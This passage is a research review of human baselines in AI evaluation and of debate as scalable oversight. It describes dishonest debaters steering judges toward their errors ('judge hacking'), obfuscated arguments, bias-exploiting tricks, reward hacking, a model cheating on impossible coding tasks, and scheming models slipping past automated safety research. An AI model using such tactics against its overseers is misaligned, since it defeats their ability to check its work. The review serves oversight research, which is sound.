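Researchers can test people in the same way before using them to check others. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an annotator looked for wrong labels in image collections that included items with known answers. The annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted 29% of the wrong labels. The researchers could therefore correct their estimates. If such an annotator flags 20% of labels, about 28% (0.20/0.71) are actually wrong. The 29% comes from only about 14 wrong labels, so the correction is uncertain.

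In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people scored 102 pairs of database entries for whether they referred to the same thing. The correct answer was known for every pair, so the researchers could check the scores against the truth as well as measure agreement between the two people (kappa = 0.90). True matches scored almost eight points higher on average than false ones.

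### Published standards for human baselines

In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), they found small samples of easily recruited people, different test items for people and models, and results with no measure of uncertainty.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew on that review for a reporting standard. It covers tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities, but most of it would suit any comparison with people. It asks developers to report:

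- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them;
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's;
- how much time they had and used, what tools they could use, and what rewarded them for doing well.

The standard also recommends calculating in advance how many people a study needs to detect a difference that matters. In its invented example, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 72%, so a model that scored 70% would not clearly have beaten them. With 1,500 such experts, the interval would shrink to about one point either side, but the average would still reflect any mistakes the experts share.

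If the human participants are poorly motivated or have too little time, the human baseline is lower and the model looks more capable. McCaslin and colleagues note that in a test of dangerous abilities, this could lead a developer to overstate the risk.

*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models design research experiments, took unusual care to get a strong human baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience related to their tasks and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task under the same compute and time limits as the models, and the best attempt became the baseline. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two attempts averages about 0.56 standard deviations above a typical one, so a model that scores below the baseline may still match an ordinary expert.

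*SciPredict* (2026) asked experts to predict the results of experiments in their own fields and to say how confident they were. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, reports no human pass rate, on the grounds that the rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. McCaslin and colleagues' standard allows developers to omit a human baseline if they explain why and give readers another way to interpret the score.

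### What systematic error adds to the list

These recommendations mostly guard against a noisy or unrepresentative baseline. When people may be reliably wrong, researchers also need to report accuracy separately for each kind of item, because response bias can raise accuracy on one kind and lower it on the other. Readers can also use separate figures to find reporting errors. Wang and colleagues report that people reached 81% accuracy on Veo clips but only 64% on F1, a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of "fake" verdicts that are right. On a balanced test, 81% accuracy would require an F1 of at least 77%.

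The researcher should also report sensitivity and, where possible, scores on forced choices between pairs.

Measuring individual items takes far more answers. DF26 has about 1,150 human verdicts on fakes drawn from a pool of 1,685, fewer than one per clip, so it can show which generators fool people but not which clips do. With 40 answers to an item, a researcher has about an 80% chance of detecting that people get it right only 30% of the time. Items that look misleading still need a second round of answers, as in Liang and colleagues' study of crisis clips.

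Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* likewise says that capturing the range of human opinion often takes more than ten raters per item. It recommends adding items instead if the aim is only to see whether a model matches the majority. That is sensible for this purpose, but more items will not show where the majority is wrong.

Finding those items requires ground truth that doesn't come from the same kind of judgment. Outside detection studies, it can come from running code, waiting for an outcome or planting errors. If none of these is possible, the researcher can report agreement but shouldn't call it accuracy.

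An expert comparison group helps show whether a low human score comes from the items or from the people. On pairs of faces, untrained super-recognisers scored 54% and ordinary people 42%, so a model at 50% would beat ordinary people but not the super-recognisers. Experts can share mistakes too, so the researcher has to mark their answers against the same ground truth.

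## Can AI-assisted oversight work if the judge has systematic errors?

AI-assisted oversight can work if the verdict does not depend on the questions people get wrong. Much of the research concerns debate, in which two models argue and a person decides which is right. In theory, a modified debate can tolerate a small share of human errors, but debaters may be able to steer people towards those errors. In experiments, debate has helped people more than a single AI adviser, though partly because that adviser was wrong half the time.

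### How debate is meant to work

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the model for winning. The person doesn't have to find the flaws in an answer, because the opposing debater has an incentive to point them out. The proposal rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

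People can't judge a very large question directly, so in a recursive debate the models break it into smaller ones. Suppose one model claims that a program is secure because each of its ten parts is secure. The second model picks the part it rates weakest, the first divides that part into ten pieces, and they repeat the process. After four rounds they have narrowed the dispute to one of 10,000 pieces, which is small enough for a person to check. The person can ignore the other 9,999 because if the second model had found a flaw in one of them, it would have led the debate there.

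### Where the argument assumes a reliable judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats debate as a shortcut for a calculation too large to run in full, such as having people check all 10,000 pieces of a program. Debate can only be as safe as the full calculation. If people would approve an insecure program even after checking every piece, debate will not correct their mistake.

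Asking several people the same question reduces noise but not systematic error. Avoiding systematic error requires asking different questions. For example, people who wrongly think a piece of code looks safe might still correctly read the result of a test that makes it fail.

Debate can also make rare errors matter more, because the debaters choose which question the human judge answers. Suppose a true claim rests on 20 smaller claims, and the judge gets 2% of such claims wrong. If the debate picked one of the 20 at random, the judge would get it wrong 2% of the time. But a dishonest critic who can predict the judge's mistakes needs only one claim that the judge would get wrong. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 33% chance that the 20 include at least one. With 100 smaller claims, the chance is 87%. Researchers call exploiting such errors "judge hacking".

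*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers would need to establish before relying on debate. Its summary lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements. Obfuscated arguments would be a problem even with a perfect judge, because a dishonest debater can hide one false step in an argument so long that the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a new form of debate to avoid this problem. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists that form of debate as still untested with people.

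### Letting the sceptic overrule some answers

Irving's post from May 2025 suggests how debate might cope with a limited number of systematic errors. He models the human judge as an oracle, which simply returns an answer to each question. He then assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of questions drawn from some distribution, which he calls μ (mu). Nobody has to know which questions those are. The debate has four steps:

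1. Alice, one of the models, argues that a statement is true. Bob, the other, tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions. The marked questions can make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument succeeds despite Bob's replacements.

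The rule protects against false statements that would win only because of human error. People err on at most an ε fraction of the questions, so Bob can mark all of their errors and substitute the right answers. The debate then proceeds as if the human were never wrong, and the false statement loses.

But Bob can also replace right answers, which may defeat a true statement. Suppose ε is 1%, and Alice has several separate arguments for a true statement, each depending on a different key question that accounts for 0.3% of μ. Bob can mark three of these questions but not four, so Alice needs at least four arguments to be sure that one survives. Irving shows that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. He is less sure what happens when their computing power is limited.

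Bob's rule has to cover every question that might come up, so it is far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, someone asks Cliff whether to overrule it, then resets Cliff to the saved state so that the rule stays the same throughout. To check that Cliff doesn't overrule too often, the organisers ask him about a random sample of questions from μ. With 10,000 questions, they could estimate a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that.

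### Steering people towards the questions they get wrong

The main difficulty is choosing μ, the distribution of questions. It could be the questions people normally face or the questions trained debaters end up asking, and these may be very different. Suppose people answer 1% of ordinary questions wrong. If half the questions in a debate come from that 1%, people will get at least half of the debate's questions wrong.

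In general, if no question comes up more than c times as often in debates as in ordinary use, the error rate in debates is at most c times the ordinary error rate ε. In this example, c is 50. A low error rate in ordinary use is therefore reassuring only if debaters can't make any question come up much more often than usual.

Each choice of μ has a drawback. If μ is the distribution of questions that debaters ask, developers can know it exactly by recording those questions. But if people are wrong on half of them, letting Bob overrule 1% of the answers won't correct the errors. If μ is instead the ordinary distribution, Bob can in principle overrule the answer to every misleading question, but he could then replace half of the answers in the debate, which would leave Alice few ways to establish a true statement. Developers also may not know the ordinary distribution. A type of question that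 never arises in ordinary use wouldn't count towards the limit, so people could be wrong about it every time without violating Irving's assumption.

### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could measure ε. For many important questions, researchers have no correct answers to compare people's answers with.

One approach Irving offered is to compare ordinary judges' answers with more accurate ones, which developers can sometimes get by spending more, for example on teams of specialists with more time. If specialists checked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no errors, developers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. But this counts only errors that the specialists recognise, so it misses any mistakes they share with the ordinary judges.

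The other approach is to raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task, then reduce it slightly. Irving conceded that it "isn't amazing". This approach gives the largest ε at which debate is still useful, but people's actual error rate could be higher.

Wei Dai also asked which claims have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors. His example replaces the human judge with an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no general method can do. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of all possible programs are relevant to this one, so Bob can overrule every useful answer while staying within the ε-fraction. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

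Irving's reply did not address this example. Wei Dai was unsure how relevant it was, but many practical questions have the same feature. Questions about one particular program or experiment are a tiny share of all the questions people face, so Bob could overrule all of them without exceeding his limit. This would be harder if Bob had to choose his rule before he knew the statement, but in Irving's version he chooses afterwards. The protocol may therefore reject false claims well but reject too many true ones to be useful.

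### What happens when people judge debates

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In human trials at OpenAI in 2020, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments. In two studies from 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts.

Later studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar set-up. Debate again helped the judges, and human judges did better than model judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered more kinds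 of task but used models as judges instead of people. In that study, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly when the debaters had no extra information.

In these experiments, the debaters have an obvious way to help, which is to quote from the hidden text. It is less clear whether debate can correct people who already hold a false belief. Two more recent trials tested this.

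Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, before and after an exchange with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy went from 61% to 60% with the adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over the adviser was 15 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics, the advantage was about five points and was not statistically significant.

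Debate also improved calibration compared with consultancy. People's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always reporting 50% confidence.

### An adviser who is right half the time

The researchers assigned the single adviser a side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer in about half the sessions. Rahman and colleagues report figures separately for each situation, and combining them shows how much this mattered.

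| Help from AI | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Two debaters, one on each side | 448 | 63% | 70% |

People scored well below chance when the adviser was wrong. If they responded in the same way to an adviser who was right more often, they would be as accurate as after debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. With an adviser who was right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than after debate. Always accepting that adviser's answer would raise this to 75%. In practice, people might trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right.

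An even split is still a sensible test of oversight because it shows how people would fare against a model that argues for false answers as readily as true ones. But it doesn't show that debate would beat an ordinary assistant that tries to be accurate.

People also tended to agree with the adviser, accepting its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Under the signal detection model, people who were equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones but had no such tendency would have been right about 63% of the time. That is still below the 70% for debate, so hearing both sides seems to have done more than remove the tendency to agree.

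### Correcting people who start out wrong

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 507 people, most of whom judged a single exchange. The topics were unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the people started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The debaters and the adviser were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the adviser again argued for the wrong answer half the time.

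Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who judged the same question again after reading a debate, and went from 51% to 49% among those who dealt with a single adviser. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence. Judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so chance could explain the nine-point gap in final accuracy. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

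Another group read debates and then discussed them with other people. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after reading, and the discussion did not raise it further. Across the two groups, people were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, which is clearly better than guessing. Those who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so confidence was a useful guide overall, though it could have been misleading on some questions.

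These results suggest that debate can help people overcome a false belief, at least on questions with two short answers. But Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no specialist verified them.

Replacing people with model judges did not work reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. An instructed belief may not resemble a real one, but the result shows that debate can make a judge with a false belief even less accurate.

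### Debaters who exploit the judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments using one of four tricks: repeating an early claim to anchor the reader, reasoning fallaciously, adding jargon or making the argument longer. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

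The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each of the four tricks had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any single one. Only 30% of people correctly identified which side was using a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

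The average may overstate what such tricks usually achieve, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models. The study shows that a debater would benefit from using the tricks, but not that training would teach a model to use them, because the researchers instructed the debaters to use them.

If both debaters used the same trick, its effects might cancel out, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this. In that case, a judge's weakness for long or technical arguments would do the most damage when only the dishonest side exploits it. A judge's false belief doesn't cancel this way, because it helps only the side that agrees with it.

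People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But they used only four stories and never swapped the order within a story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories. The pair in which that side spoke second may have been more misleading. In either case, people made a systematic error that debate did not remove.

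In all three of these recent trials, the researchers prompted the models to debate but did not train them to do so. Training models to win could make honest debaters better at exposing errors, but it could also make dishonest ones better at exploiting people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained models to debate mathematics problems, using verdicts from a model judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly, compared with training a single model on the judge's scores. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, but a model judge marking mathematics may have different weaknesses from a person judging a less precise question.

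*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### When AI systems do the safety research

Developers may need reliable oversight most when they use AI systems to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Irving warns that many organisations plan to oversee this research with methods like debate, while people tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes. That optimism would be a systematic error in judging the research.

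Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated alignment research could mislead developers even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They imagine a series of models, each helping to establish whether the next is safe. The research ends in an overall estimate of the probability that the next model is "scheming", meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Much of the work involves judgments that have no clear standard and that people tend to get wrong, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one.

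Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers might miss more of those made by AI:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers miss them.
- Models may make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.
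- AI systems could produce so much research that people have to review it quickly, and some of it may use ideas that no human reviewer can follow.

The first reason follows from how selection works, as in the earlier example of judges who discard only the wrong answers they recognise. The second is less certain, because an unfamiliar mistake can also be easy to spot. Bowkis and colleagues cite the behaviour of current models as a sign of the problem, including that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases on impossible coding tasks. This shows that models produce bad work, but researchers caught those attempts. The claim that AI-written research will contain more undetected errors than human research remains a prediction.

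### Ten studies that share one flaw

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound on its own terms. Ten studies may all suggest that a model is safe, but they provide much less evidence than they seem to if they rely on the same mistaken assumption. AI systems that do research may be especially likely to share assumptions if they share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

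Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten studies all give reassuring results. A working method gives a reassuring result for every safe model and for half of the scheming ones. Each method has a 10% chance of being useless, in which case it always gives a reassuring result.

| How the ten studies are related | Chance that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten methods that fail independently | 0.25% |
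| One method shared by all ten | 9% |

Both rows have the same ten results and the same reliability for each study taken alone. An assessment that wrongly treated the methods as independent would understate the risk by a factor of about 36. More studies using the shared method would barely help, because the 10% chance that the method is useless would remain.

In many fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point to the 19th-century belief that light travels through a substance called the aether, which physicists abandoned after experiments and a better theory. Safety researchers may not get that chance, because a developer might not discover that an assessment was wrong until it had released a dangerous model.

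### Training on easier tasks

One way forward is to train a model on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill generalises to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it gets better at designing new ones. This is plausible because both tasks require understanding what makes models behave honestly or dishonestly.

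But good results on the easier task don't show that the skill has carried over to the harder one. Models already write well even though writing has no precise standard of success, but Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers could train that skill directly. If the existing honesty tests are flawed, a model that predicts their results perfectly may have learned to reproduce the flaws.

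Systematic error adds a further reason for doubt, because a model that learns to give correct answers can be hard to distinguish from one that learns to give answers people approve of. The two behave differently only on tasks that people misjudge, so training and testing on other tasks can't tell them apart. A developer could use misleading tasks with known answers, but would have to find enough of them and make them similar to the real work.

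Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of tasks with known answers. Experts can mark work that non-experts can't judge, and researchers can use completed projects that are too recent to appear in a model's training data. Either source would let researchers test directly whether skill carries over. The result would be more convincing for tasks of similar difficulty than for research beyond any human expert, where no one could run the same test, so Bowkis and colleagues also call for a better theory of when generalisation works.

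### Breaking the work into smaller judgments

The alternative is to improve the judgments themselves, through debate or other ways of dividing a hard task into easier ones. This helps as long as people judge the smaller questions more accurately than the original one, even if some of those are still hard. Researchers can measure whether they do on tasks with known answers.

Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgments, such as how relevant an experiment is to a new model, and experts may disagree about them or make the same mistake. The answers are also hard to recombine. In a debate, one false step is enough to defeat a logical argument, but in a safety assessment each answer is a probability, and the result depends on how the uncertainties are related. Someone who correctly judged each of the ten studies in the example above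 could still reach the wrong conclusion by assuming that the studies' methods were independent.

Having an AI system pick out a few key studies would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then depend on its judgment of which studies matter. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest having AI systems condense a body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another system can predict the original conclusions from them. People could review the smaller set more thoroughly. But if the original conclusions share a mistake, new studies with a perfect score would preserve it.

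A more direct test is to plant errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team instruct a model to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Researchers could then see which kinds of mistakes people miss and whether debate or another method helps. Planted errors may not resemble the ones training would produce, so a high detection rate would be weaker evidence of safety than a low rate would be evidence of danger.
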